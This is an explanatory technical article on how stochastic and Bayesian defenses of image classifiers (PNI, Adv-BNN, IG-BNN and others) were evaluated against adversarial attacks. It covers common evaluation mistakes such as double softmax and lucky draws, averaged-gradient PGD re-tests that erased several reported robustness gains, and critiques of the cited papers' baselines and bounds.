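The most common mistake was to apply softmax twice. Softmax is the function that turns a network's raw class scores into probabilities. Standard attack software takes raw scores and applies softmax itself, but a Bayesian network returns averaged probabilities, which a second softmax flattens. With ten classes, a network that gives the true class a probability of 1 appears to give it 0.23, and one that gives all its probability to a wrong class appears to give the true class 0.085. The loss can then vary only between 1.46 and 2.46. *Attacking Bayes* attributes the weakness of the attacks to this flattening. Since PGD uses only the sign of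 the gradient, the flattening alone may weaken it only slightly, but it would do more harm to attacks that use the gradient's size. It also misleads anyone who checks the loss to see whether the attack is working. The fix is to take the logarithm of the averaged probabilities directly, after adding a tiny constant in case a probability is zero.

Numerical overflow is more damaging. If the raw scores are very large, softmax returns exactly 0 or 1 and the computed gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD doesn't change the picture, and the network looks robust. For one defense, *Attacking Bayes* divided the scores by 100 while making the adversarial pictures, then tested them on the original network. Stochastic activation pruning had the opposite problem. Its gradients exploded because it divided by numbers close to zero, until Athalye and colleagues corrected it.

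Another evaluation computed the gradient on a single randomly drawn network and used a step size many thousands of times larger than the radius. In the random-walk picture, every step moves each pixel to one end of its range, so the pixel's final position depends only on the sign of the last gradient. Fifteen steps therefore do no more than one, and a pixel like the one above averages 0.16ε. *Attacking Bayes* reset the step to a tenth of the radius.

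Batch normalization layers rescale activations using averages over the whole batch of pictures, so if the tester leaves them in training mode, the output for one picture depends on the others in its batch. At test time these layers should use fixed averages, while dropout and other noise stay on. Software often has one switch for both, so it is easy to set one of them wrongly.

### Restarts and lucky draws

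All the mistakes above make a defense look stronger than it is, but careless scoring can make it look weaker. Keeping the worst result from several restarts is correct for a deterministic network, because a misclassified picture stays misclassified. A stochastic network sometimes misclassifies a picture by chance, so keeping the worst result can count chance errors as successful attacks.

Suppose a network classifies an altered picture correctly in 95% of draws of the noise. If the tester restarts the attack ten times, checks each result with one draw, and counts the picture as broken after any error, this will happen about 40% of the time. An attack that checks after each of 100 steps and stops at the first error would almost certainly count the picture as broken.

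Averaging the prediction over a few draws is not always enough. A network might classify an image correctly in 60% of draws, with about the same confidence when right as when wrong. The average over many draws is then correct, but an average over ten draws has about a 17% chance of being wrong. Over ten restarts, the chance of at least one wrong prediction is 84%. With 150 draws, the chance of error per restart is below 1%.

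*Stochastic Security* (2020) makes this objection to both attackers and defenders, who typically scored pictures with one draw or with the 10 to 30 they used for the attack. It defines the defended classifier as the average over all draws, which is a deterministic function, and requires enough draws to approximate it well before anyone declares a picture broken. About 150 were enough for the defense in that paper. It takes less computation to choose the worst picture from the restarts using a few draws and then score only that picture with many new ones. The draws must be new because the worst score out of ten is partly due to luck.

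Popovic and colleagues used five restarts for both the single-draw and the averaged attack on PNI. Luck would help both attacks, so it probably explains little of the difference between them.

A lucky draw does count if the attacker can submit the same picture many times. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "nag factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. A network that is right with probability p on each try is right on all N tries with probability p^N. For the picture with p = 0.95, ten tries reduce this to 60%. Lucas and colleagues tested randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the picture and takes a majority vote. Even with the 100 copies that its designers used, the random version was less robust against repeated tries than the same defense with fixed noise. Robust accuracy normally assumes one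 submission, so a tester who counts repeated tries should report how many.

### Checking the attack

The simplest additional test is to attack the network with its noise switched off. For PNI that means setting the noise to zero, and for Adv-BNN it means using the mean μ of every weight. The network is then deterministic and has exact gradients, so ordinary PGD can attack it. The tester runs the noisy network on the resulting pictures. If they lower its accuracy more than the averaged attack did, the averaged attack missed pictures that do more damage. If they lower it less, the test is inconclusive, since the two networks may have different weak points.

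Rakin and colleagues also switched off PNI's noise, but they measured the noise-free network's accuracy. Here the noise-free network only supplies candidate pictures for the noisy one.

The paper on hierarchical random switching included an attack of this kind, which fixed one path through the network. *Attacking Bayes* recommends attacking the mean weights or several fixed samples whenever a network seems robust. It used this approach on a network with dropout when the gradients of ordinary PGD were shrinking. The attack started from pictures that fooled the network without dropout, and 40 further steps left the random network with 2% accuracy.

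Lucas and colleagues go further and fix the noise in the defense itself by resetting the random seed before each prediction. The tester can then use any attack designed for deterministic networks, and restarts work as usual. This hardly changed the measured robustness of two defenses. For a third, which adds noise to the picture and removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise), accuracy under Auto-PGD was 88% with random noise, 83% when alternating between two fixed noise patterns and 67% with one. The lower figures could mean that random noise really helps or that it hides adversarial pictures from the attack, and the experiment cannot show which. Fixing the noise tests only the fixed network, so the random version still needs to be tested with the averaged attack.

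AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks behind RobustBench, has a separate mode for random defenses. This mode runs two versions of Auto-PGD, averaging 20 gradients at each step, and leaves out the other two attacks. Lee and colleagues found Auto-PGD much weaker than plain PGD against Adv-BNN and GradDiv, so a tester should also run plain averaged PGD and report the lower accuracy for each network.

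*Attacking Bayes* also advises checking that the gradients never shrink to zero during the attack, and raising the radius until the network breaks. Popovic and colleagues want averaged attacks added to Athalye and colleagues' list of symptoms of obfuscated gradients. They warn that even the longer list may miss some cases.

### The cost

Each gradient takes one forward-backward pass, so the attack needs T × n × R passes per picture, where R is the number of restarts. Popovic and colleagues used 10 steps, 25 draws and 5 restarts, or 1,250 passes, while their noise-free baseline needed 50. Over the 5,000 validation pictures in their set of 100 ImageNet classes, that is 6.25 million passes for one network at one radius. For all 1,000 classes and 50,000 pictures, they cut the draws to 5, which still took 12.5 million passes. *Attacking Bayes* uses 40 steps and 10 draws, or 400 passes per picture,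 plus 100 forward passes to score the result. AutoAttack's mode for random defenses takes about 4,000 passes per picture in its usual configuration of 100 steps.

Limited memory can slow the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* used five draws partly because the extra runs would not fit in memory together and had to be done one after another. For PGD, sequential draws need little storage because the attacker only has to keep a running total of the gradients.

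The extra computation matters more in training. Adversarial training with 10 single-draw steps takes 11 passes per picture, including the one that updates the weights. With 10 draws per step it takes 101, about nine times as many. This is a practical reason to train PNI and Adv-BNN on single-draw attacks, but it leaves open whether training on averaged attacks would work better. Zimmermann tried this with Adv-BNN on STL-10.

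The computing time an attacker needs should not count as a defense, though. Athalye and colleagues argue that if two networks are otherwise equally robust, but adversarial pictures take one second to make for one and ten seconds for the other, the one that takes longer to attack is no more robust.

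## What re-testing found for noise injection and Adv-BNN

Zimmermann attacked Adv-BNN with averaged gradients in 2019, and Popovic and colleagues did the same to PNI in 2022. Both found that the defense no longer outperformed plain adversarial training. But they tested on STL-10 and ImageNet, while noise defenses were known mainly for their results on CIFAR-10. Several groups have re-tested the noise layers on CIFAR-10, with conflicting results.

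### The case for PNI

Rakin and colleagues expected the objection that noise merely spoils the attack. They checked PNI against the five symptoms of misleading gradients that Athalye and colleagues had listed, and reported that it showed none of them:

- One-step attacks did not beat multi-step attacks. FGSM left the ResNet-20 with weight noise at 54.48% accuracy, and 7-step PGD left it at 45.94%.
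- Black-box attacks did not beat white-box attacks. Adversarial pictures made on a noise-free, adversarially trained ResNet-18 left a ResNet-18 with weight noise at 75.13%.
- An unlimited radius brought accuracy to 0%.
- A larger radius helped the attacker.
- They ran no random search. They argued that this symptom matters only if gradient attacks fail, and theirs succeeded once the radius was large enough.

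The last argument misses the point, because the symptom is about pictures that PGD overlooks at the same radius.

They also ran PGD for up to 100 steps, reasoning that if single-draw gradients were misleading, enough steps should eventually break the defense. Accuracy stopped falling at about 40 steps, and the noisy networks stayed ahead of plain adversarial training. Liu and colleagues had made the same argument for Adv-BNN. The argument fails in both cases because steps of 0.01, the usual size in these experiments, are too large for the noise to cancel out.

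The transfer experiment was run in both directions. Adversarial images made on the noisy ResNet-18 left the noise-free one with 75.23% accuracy, and images made on the noise-free network left the noisy one with 75.13%. Rakin and colleagues concluded that noise does not weaken the attack. But the two networks start from different clean accuracies. Jeddi and colleagues list 85.5% for a noise-free ResNet-18 and 87.2% for one with PNI. If those figures apply here, the transferred images lowered accuracy by about 10 points on the noise-free network and 12 on the noisy one. The difference is small, and it is hard to interpret without a transfer test between two noise-free networks.

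### PNI on ImageNet

Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with and without PNI. They tested each network at the radius it was trained for, using 10 PGD steps and 5 restarts. They ran the attack twice on the noisy networks, once with one noise draw per step and once with 25.

| Noise in ResNet-50 | Clean, 2/255 | One draw, 2/255 | 25 draws, 2/255 | Clean, 4/255 | One draw, 4/255 | 25 draws, 4/255 |
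|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.90% | 65.44% | – | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| Weights, one α per layer | 83.16% | 70.26% | 62.70% | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Weights, one α per channel | 84.50% | 68.92% | 60.02% | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| Weights, one α per weight | 83.18% | 68.74% | 61.70% | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| Layer outputs, one α per layer | 85.06% | 66.74% | 59.04% | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
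| Layer outputs, one α per channel | 85.20% | 66.64% | 59.08% | 81.92% | 55.92% | 43.34% |

All ten noisy networks beat their baseline under the single-draw attack but fell below it when the attack averaged over noise draws. At 4/255, the default version of PNI, with one α per layer, went from 9.7 points ahead of its baseline to 6.4 points behind. The standard error on 5,000 test pictures is about 0.7 points, so chance in the test set can't explain a swing that large.

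Popovic and colleagues repeated the comparison on all 1,000 classes with DeiT-S, a transformer, which is built around attention, unlike the ResNets. They fine-tuned a pre-trained model adversarially for 20 epochs and put noise on the weights of only one layer in each block. The noise-free network scored 42.33% at 2/255 and 27.24% at 4/255. With one α per layer, PNI scored 44.84% and 31.07% under the single-draw attack, but 40.60% and 25.90% when the attack averaged over draws. The deficits of 1.7 and 1.3 points are small, but the test set has 50,000 pictures and the other two versions of PNI show the same pattern. The attack averaged over only 5 draws, and using more would probably widen the gap.

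These experiments don't reproduce the original ones, because the data set, networks, radii and training are all different. Rakin and colleagues used 7 attack steps in training, while Popovic and colleagues used a faster method by Wong, Rice and Kolter that takes a single step slightly larger than the radius. Popovic and colleagues report one figure per network, with no spread over repeated training runs. They also don't say whether they kept PNI's mixed loss, which gives half the weight to clean pictures. If they did and trained the baseline without it, the loss alone would account for some of PNI's extra clean accuracy and some of its lost robustness.

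### Why the checklist missed it

Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers, including those on PNI, Learn2Perturb, WCA-Net and GradDiv, that used the five symptoms to test whether a defense obfuscates gradients. They offer PNI as a counterexample to this test because it shows none of the symptoms, yet its advantage disappears under averaging.

Rakin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks passed the list. The failure was on the ImageNet networks, and Popovic and colleagues did not rerun the list on those. Their results do show that the one-step symptom was absent, since FGSM was weaker than PGD on every network.

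A defense can pass these tests even if noise hampers PGD, because each symptom compares PGD with something much weaker and so appears only if noise has damaged PGD badly. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, PNI's accuracy was about 75% on transferred pictures and about 49% under white-box PGD, so noise would have had to weaken PGD by some 26 points before the black-box symptom appeared. In the ImageNet test at 4/255, noise weakened the attack by 16 points. This is more than enough to make a worse network look better, but too little to trigger the symptom if transfer attacks are as weak there. The unlimited-radius test is even easier to pass, because an attacker who can change the picture without limit can succeed with poor gradients.

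### Adv-BNN on STL-10

Zimmermann reproduced Liu and colleagues' scores for Adv-BNN using their released code and trained networks. Zimmermann then tuned the training of the noise-free baseline, which made it more robust than the published one, and attacked Adv-BNN with averaged gradients. The attacks ran for 150 steps, and Adv-BNN averaged its predictions over 40 draws.

| Network, STL-10 | Clean | 0.035, one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw | 0.07, averaged |
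|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, as published | 63.2% | 27.4% | – | 7.0% | – |
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained on averaged attacks | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

At radius 0.035, Liu and colleagues reported a lead of 10.2 points. The lead fell to 7.0 points against the retuned baseline, and to −0.3 when the attack also used averaging. At radius 0.07, the reported lead of 14.1 points fell to 10.3 and then to −2.2. At both radii, the weak attack therefore accounts for more of the original lead than the weak baseline does.

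The two-page comment covers only STL-10, because Zimmermann found problems in the published code for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143. Adv-BNN's largest reported lead was on ImageNet-143. The comment also doesn't give the number of draws in the averaged attack. This matters less because too few draws would make Adv-BNN look more robust than it is, and it showed no lead anyway.

The table's entry for the network trained on averaged attacks, 31.2% under the single-draw attack at 0.07, looks wrong. Doubling the radius lowered the other networks' scores by 16 to 20 points under this attack, but lowered this one's by only 7. The same number appears in the column to the left, for the averaged attack at 0.035, so it may be a copying error. The averaged scores don't depend on it.

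### The noise also weakens the training attack

PNI and Adv-BNN both train on single-draw PGD, so noise that weakens a tester's attack also weakens the training attack. A network trained on the resulting images learns to resist smaller changes than the stated radius allows. Training at a smaller radius generally gives higher clean accuracy and lower robustness, so weakened training should have the same effect.

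Zimmermann tested this by retraining Adv-BNN on averaged attacks. Clean accuracy fell from 59.9% to 53.2%, while accuracy under the averaged attack rose from 30.3% to 31.2% at radius 0.035 and from 8.6% to 13.4% at 0.07. A stronger training attack would move both accuracies in these directions.

The retrained Adv-BNN beats the retuned baseline by 0.6 points at radius 0.035 and 2.6 points at 0.07, but its clean accuracy is 0.7 points lower. Zimmermann does not consider the advantage established, because it could come from the choice of hyperparameters. Only the difference at 0.07 is clearly larger than the sampling error of the 8,000-image test set, and that radius is more than twice the one used in training.

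PNI may have had larger deficits than Adv-BNN in the ImageNet tests because training used one-step attacks, which have no later steps to correct for a misleading random draw. The deficits that Popovic and colleagues measured may therefore overstate those of PNI trained with 7-step attacks. They didn't try training on averaged gradients.

Noise can also help one-step training. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) reports that one-step training without noise often produced networks that could be fooled by SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs on randomly changed images. Adding a noise-injection layer at the start of the network prevented this. The benefit comes from stopping the network from overfitting to a weak training attack, so it doesn't show that noise improves on multi-step adversarial training.

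### Robustness traded for clean accuracy

The re-tests suggest that noise mostly moves a network along the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On ImageNet, every noisy network had higher clean accuracy than its baseline and lower accuracy under the averaged attack. The versions of PNI that gained more clean accuracy also generally lost more robustness. On ResNet-50 at 4/255, the version with one α per weight gained the least clean accuracy (1.6 points) and lost the least robustness (2.9 points), while the version with one α per channel gained the most (4.4) and lost the most (8.3). The order is almost the same at 2/255, and on DeiT-S it holds exactly at both radii.

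The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness varies. At 4/255, DeiT-S with one α per layer gained 3.7 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.3 points of robustness, though the robustness was measured with only 5 noise draws. With the same kind of noise at 2/255, ResNet-50 was worse overall, gaining 0.3 points of clean accuracy and losing 2.7 points of robustness.

Noise without adversarial training shows the opposite trade-off. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) attacked its networks with 80 draws per step. Weak noise (a standard deviation of 0.01) did not reduce clean accuracy but added little robustness. Strong noise (0.5) added more robustness but lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points. The paper acknowledges that these results would look weaker with far more draws.

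For Adv-BNN, the two STL-10 baselines allow a rough check of whether the noise does more than trade clean accuracy for robustness. Retuning lowered the noise-free network's clean accuracy by 9.3 points and raised its robustness by 3.2 points at 0.035 and 3.8 at 0.07. On a straight line between the two baselines, a noise-free network with Adv-BNN's clean accuracy of 59.9% would score about 28.5% at 0.035 and 8.3% at 0.07. Adv-BNN scores 30.3% and 8.6% under the averaged attack, which is 1.8 and 0.3 points higher, so the noise may help a little beyond the trade-off. But the published baseline faced a 20-step attack and the retuned one a 150-step attack, and a line through two points only crudely approximates the real curve.

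A proper control would train noise-free networks at several smaller radii and test them all at the full radius. The default PNI network trained at 4/255 had 82.0% clean accuracy, close to the 82.9% of the noise-free network trained at 2/255. If that noise-free network kept more than 44.5% accuracy under attack at 4/255, training at a smaller radius would have been a better way to get about the same clean accuracy, with much less computation. Popovic and colleagues trained that network but tested it only at 2/255.

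### Re-tests on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, averaging reduces accuracy less. In Jeddi and colleagues' test with 80 draws, it lowered PNI's accuracy by less than a percentage point, if they used the same ResNet-18 as in their single-draw test.

The same paper's results on Adv-BNN's reliability are less favorable. Jeddi and colleagues trained eight ResNets with Adv-BNN, and clean accuracy ranged from 63% to 82%. On a ResNet-20, its clean accuracy was 65.8%, with a spread of 5.9 points, compared with 83.8% for plain adversarial training. On a ResNet-20 with 1.5 times as many channels, its accuracy under single-draw PGD was 28.1%, below the 42.0% that Rakin and colleagues had reported for plain adversarial training. Jeddi and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian network needs careful design for each architecture. Since they were comparing Adv-BNN with their own method, they may not have tuned it much.

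Dziedzic and Krishnan independently retrained PNI on a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They attacked it with averaged PGD and with the C&W attack, and give the results as charts. Under C&W, PNI was slightly more accurate than plain adversarial training only when the attack could make large changes. RSE with adversarial training was more accurate than PNI under both attacks. Without adversarial training, RSE lost about 10 points of accuracy when the attack averaged over 10 draws of the noise, and further draws lowered it little more.

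The re-tests also show why black-box tests of noisy networks can mislead. The Boundary attack starts from a picture that the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. On noisy networks, only about 20% of the starting pictures were still misclassified when the network classified them again, and the attack failed because it could not follow the moving boundary. Judged by the second symptom on the list, this failure counts in favor of the defense.

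### Averaging over nearby pictures as well

The harshest CIFAR-10 results come from Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*. This is the group that designed WCA-Net. They argue that noisy defenses also make the loss rough, so that even a well-averaged gradient at one picture says little about the slope a short distance away. Their attack therefore averages over m nearby pictures as well as n draws of the noise:

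$$\hat g = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_{x'} L\big(f(x'+\eta_i;\,w,z_j),y\big), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I)$$

They set m and n to 16, for 256 gradients per step, and s to 0.05 on normalized images. If s is too small, the smoothing has no effect, and if it is too large, the nearby images differ too much to be informative.

Under a 10-step attack at radius 8/255, averaging over 16 draws lowered PNI's accuracy from 50.6% to 49.1%. Smoothing alone lowered it to 48.7%, and the two together to 34.8%. Learn2Perturb's accuracy fell from 58.9% to 54.4% with averaging and to 47.2% with both. SE-SNN's fell from 46.6% to 39.5% with averaging and to 21.3% with both. The original SE-SNN paper had reported 74.3% under FGSM.

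Eustratiadis and colleagues conclude that smoothing and averaging solve separate problems. Their evidence doesn't fully show this, because the combined attack uses 256 gradients, 16 times as many as either part alone. They tried each part alone with up to 32 samples and could not match the combination, but 32 is far fewer than 256. Some of the extra damage may come from more averaging.

The result for WCA-Net is the most credible because it goes against the group's own defense. WCA-Net scored 71.4% under PGD with 50 draws in their earlier paper, but 58.4% with 16 draws in the re-test. Its score fell to 53.3% when smoothing was added, and to 37.6% when that attack ran for 100 steps. The most likely reason for the first 13-point drop is that the later attack took steps about three times as large, since using fewer draws should have made it weaker.

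Other figures in the paper are harder to trust. Without smoothing, increasing the attack from 10 to 100 steps lowered PNI's accuracy from 49.4% to 31.4% and Learn2Perturb's from 56.1% to 20.5%. Rakin and colleagues had seen no such drop for PNI on the same architecture. One possible cause is scoring that counts an image as misclassified if any single noise draw produces an error, which lowers measured accuracy more under longer attacks, but the paper doesn't describe its scoring in enough detail to tell. The two 10-step figures are also identical to the ones Jeddi and colleagues published in 2020, although Eustratiadis and colleagues say they retrained the noisy networks. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, PNI's accuracy under 10-step PGD rises from 22.2% on a ResNet-18 to 51.6% on a wide ResNet, whereas widening a network had raised it by only about 3 points in the original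 CIFAR-10 experiments.

In the table of re-tests, "Lead" is a network's accuracy under the averaged attack minus that of a noise-free, adversarially trained network from the same experiments. In the ImageNet rows, PNI means weight noise with one α per layer.

| Defense | Tested by | Pictures and radius | One draw | Averaged (draws) | Averaged and smoothed | Noise-free network | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
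| PNI | Popovic and colleagues | ImageNet, 100 classes, 2/255 | 70.26% | 62.70% (25) | – | 65.44% | −2.7 |
| PNI | Popovic and colleagues | ImageNet, 100 classes, 4/255 | 60.60% | 44.50% (25) | – | 50.94% | −6.4 |
| PNI | Popovic and colleagues | ImageNet, DeiT-S, 2/255 | 44.84% | 40.60% (5) | – | 42.33% | −1.7 |
| PNI | Popovic and colleagues | ImageNet, DeiT-S, 4/255 | 31.07% | 25.90% (5) | – | 27.24% | −1.3 |
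| PNI | Jeddi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.42% | 48.65% (80) | – | 43.9% | +4.8 |
| PNI | Eustratiadis and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.6% | 49.1% (16) | 34.8% | – | – |
| Learn2Perturb | Jeddi and colleagues (its designers) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.06% | 53.34% (80) | – | 43.9% | +9.4 |
| Learn2Perturb | Eustratiadis and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58.9% | 54.4% (16) | 47.2% | – | – |
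| SE-SNN | Eustratiadis and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.6% | 39.5% (16) | 21.3% | – | – |
| WCA-Net | Eustratiadis and colleagues (its designers) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 72.0% | 58.4% (16) | 53.3% | – | – |
| Adv-BNN | Zimmermann | STL-10, 0.035 | 37.6% | 30.3% (not stated) | – | 30.6% | −0.3 |
| Adv-BNN | Zimmermann | STL-10, 0.07 | 21.1% | 8.6% (not stated) | – | 10.8% | −2.2 |
| Adv-BNN | Jeddi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.62% | 51.19% (80) | – | 43.9% | +7.3 |
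| Adv-BNN | Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.31% | 42.95% (10, all attacks combined) | – | 35.44% | +7.5 |

The positive leads are all on CIFAR-10, and all come from papers that proposed a new defense. Jeddi and colleagues and Lee and colleagues had no reason to favor PNI or Adv-BNN, which competed with their own defenses. But researchers proposing a noise defense also gain nothing from tuning the noise-free network, and Zimmermann removed Adv-BNN's lead on STL-10 partly by tuning that network.

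Jeddi and colleagues' noise-free ResNet-18 was also about 5 points less robust than the one Amini and colleagues tested. Compared with that stronger baseline, PNI is half a point less robust, Adv-BNN is 2 points more robust but has about 2 points less clean accuracy, and only Learn2Perturb keeps a clear lead. Under Eustratiadis and colleagues' smoothed attack, Learn2Perturb also falls below the baseline. However, they did not run that attack on a noise-free, adversarially trained network, which might have lost a few points too.

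## Later Bayesian methods, and Bayesian weights without adversarial training

Adv-BNN lost its lead on STL-10 once the attacker averaged gradients over the weights. Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, argue that its simple posterior limits its robustness. Adv-BNN gives every weight a single Gaussian, so the networks it draws are all variations on one solution. The true posterior of a neural network has many peaks, or modes, and Doan and colleagues use the term "mode collapse" for losing all but one of them. Their method, IG-BNN, keeps ten different networks and penalizes any difference between how much their predictions disagree on attacked pictures and how much they disagree on clean ones.

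### Ten networks in place of a Gaussian

IG-BNN represents the posterior by ten complete sets of weights, which Doan and colleagues call particles. An existing algorithm, Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), trains them together. If w_i is the full set of weights of network i and r is the learning rate, each update is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - r\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(w_j,w_i)\,\nabla_{w_j}L\big(f(x';w_j),y\big) - \frac{\gamma}{n}\nabla_{w_j}k(w_j,w_i)\Big]$$

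The kernel k measures how similar two networks are. It is 1 for identical weights and falls towards 0 with distance:

$$k(w_j,w_i)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|w_j-w_i\|^2}{2h^2}\Big)$$

The first term in the bracket lowers the loss on adversarial images. The second, weighted by γ = 0.01, pushes network i away from network j and is meant to keep the networks in different modes.

The first term also makes the networks share gradients. The width h is the median distance between networks, so a pair at that distance has k = 0.61. If all pairs are about equally far apart, each network follows its own gradient with weight 1 and those of the nine others with weight 0.61 each, so about 85% of the total weight is on the others' gradients. This moves the networks in the same direction, so any variety among them has to come from the small repulsion and their different starting points.

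### The information-gain term

The information gain of a picture measures how much the ten networks disagree about it:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = H\big[\mathbb{E}_w\,p(y\mid x,w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H[p(y\mid x,w)]\big]$$

H is the entropy, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. The formula is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions.

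Suppose two networks each predict probabilities for two classes. If both give 0.9 and 0.1, their average is the same as each prediction, so the information gain is 0. If one gives 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, each prediction has an entropy of 0.325, but their average is 0.5 and 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693. The information gain is the difference, 0.368.

Doan and colleagues reason that a robust network should learn as much from an attacked picture as from the clean one. They add the difference to the loss:

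$$L_{\mathrm{IG}} = \mathbb{E}_w\big[L(f(x';w),y)\big] + \lambda\,\big|\mathrm{IG}(x)-\mathrm{IG}(x')\big|$$

Here λ is 5 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on STL-10, and is separate from the KL weight. If the networks agree on the clean image and split as above on the attacked one, the penalty is 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 on STL-10. For comparison, guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of 2.3.

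The penalty does not depend on the label. If ten networks agree on the wrong class for the attacked picture, their information gain is zero, so only the ordinary loss pushes them towards the right class. The penalty would also be zero if the ten networks were identical. Doan and colleagues point this out and rely on SVGD's repulsion to keep the networks different.

The "provably" in the paper's title refers to the gap between a network's error rates on clean and attacked pictures. Averaged over networks and pictures, this gap is at most

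$$1-\exp\Big(\sum_c p_c\log p'_c\Big)$$

where p and p′ are the class probabilities for the clean and the attacked picture. Doan and colleagues' proposition also subtracts λ|IG(x) − IG(x′)| inside the exponential. That makes the expression larger, so the inequality stays true, but it was already true without the information gain.

The appendix gives a tighter version of the bound, with a KL divergence in place of the sum, but it is wrong. For example, if there are two classes and identical networks give the true class a probability of 0.5 on the clean image and 0.4 on the attacked one, the chance of error differs by 0.1, but the formula's upper bound is only 0.02. Support for the information-gain term therefore has to come from the experiments.

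### Results and the attack behind them

Doan and colleagues used the same architectures that Liu and colleagues used for Adv-BNN. They trained at radius 8/255 with 10 attack steps and tested with 20, averaging the gradient of the loss over ten networks at each step. The row for SVGD alone gives results without the information-gain term.

| Picture set | Network | Clean | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
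| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 80.3% | 58.3% | 31.1% | 10.3% |
| | Adv-BNN | 79.7% | 64.2% | 37.7% | 8.1% |
| | IG-BNN | 83.6% | 75.5% | 50.2% | 16.9% |
| STL-10 | Adversarial training | 63.2% | 46.7% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| | Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 47.9% | 31.4% | 9.1% |
| | SVGD alone | 63.6% | 54.2% | 36.6% | 19.4% |
| | IG-BNN | 64.3% | 60.0% | 48.2% | 27.3% |

The table also includes another re-test of Adv-BNN. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.035, its published lead over adversarial training was 14.3 points, and averaging reduced it to 6.6. At 0.07, Adv-BNN fell below adversarial training. On STL-10, its scores are within about a point of those Zimmermann measured.

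The adversarial training rows match Liu and colleagues' published rows to the last digit, so they are probably copies. IG-BNN still beats Zimmermann's retuned STL-10 baseline by 17.6 points at 0.035 and 16.5 at 0.07, a much larger lead than Adv-BNN ever had under an averaged attack.

Noisy gradients can't explain this lead, because IG-BNN's distribution consists of ten networks, and averaging their gradients gives the exact gradient of the average loss. IG-BNN is in effect a deterministic ensemble, so a tester can attack it as one.

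The choice of loss is a more serious concern. The attack uses the average of the networks' losses rather than the loss of their averaged prediction, which wastes the most effort when some networks are already wrong and others are still right. This seems to happen with IG-BNN. Doan and colleagues made adversarial images against single networks at radius 0.015 and tested them on the others. The attacked network's accuracy was 0%, while the other networks classified most of the images correctly. A plain adversarially trained network keeps 58.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that radius. If the experiment covered ordinary test images, each of the ten networks is far easier to break than the baseline, and the ensemble holds up only because the attack fails to break enough of them with one change. An attack on the averaged probability would better test whether such a change exists.

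The evaluation also lacks a fair baseline. IG-BNN uses ten networks, so it has ten times as many weights as the network it is compared with, and each training step runs the attack through all ten. Rakin and colleagues had gained 7 points just by making a ResNet-20 four times as wide. Comparing IG-BNN with ten adversarially trained networks whose predictions are averaged would show how much SVGD and the information gain add, but Doan and colleagues did not include this comparison.

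Their ablation on STL-10 removes one component at a time to separate the effects of SVGD and the information gain. At radius 0.035, SVGD accounts for 5.2 of the 16.8 points gained over Adv-BNN, and the information gain for the other 11.6. At 0.07, SVGD accounts for 10.3 of 18.2 points. Some of SVGD's share may come from the stronger training attack, since Zimmermann raised Adv-BNN's score at 0.07 by 4.8 points just by training on averaged gradients.

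Doan and colleagues also offer several checks against misleading gradients, but most are weak. Accuracy did not fall further between 20 and 100 attack steps, which doesn't address the choice of loss. The Square attack left 78.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.035, against 50.2% for PGD. On STL-10 it lowered clean accuracy by only 3 points, so it was too weak to reveal anything that PGD had missed. They also report over 83% accuracy under an attack limited by Euclidean distance, but they used the same radii, up to 0.07. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, a distance of 0.07 changes each by about a third of one pixel level, so almost any network would pass.

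### Is this still Bayesian inference?

*Attacking Bayes* argues that neither Adv-BNN nor IG-BNN performs Bayesian inference. Raising the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior only if the evidence, log p(D), is constant, which requires the training data D to stay the same. Adversarial training replaces D with adversarial images generated against the current q. Each update of q changes those images, so log p(D) is not constant and q does not approach a fixed posterior. IG-BNN's extra loss term moves it further from Bayesian inference.

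The worst-case probabilities are not a proper likelihood, which must add up to 1 over the possible labels. Suppose the only classes are "cat" and "dog", and a network's probability for "cat" ranges from 0.4 to 0.95 within the radius. The worst-case probability is 0.4 for a picture labelled "cat" and 0.05 for one labelled "dog", and these add up to only 0.45.

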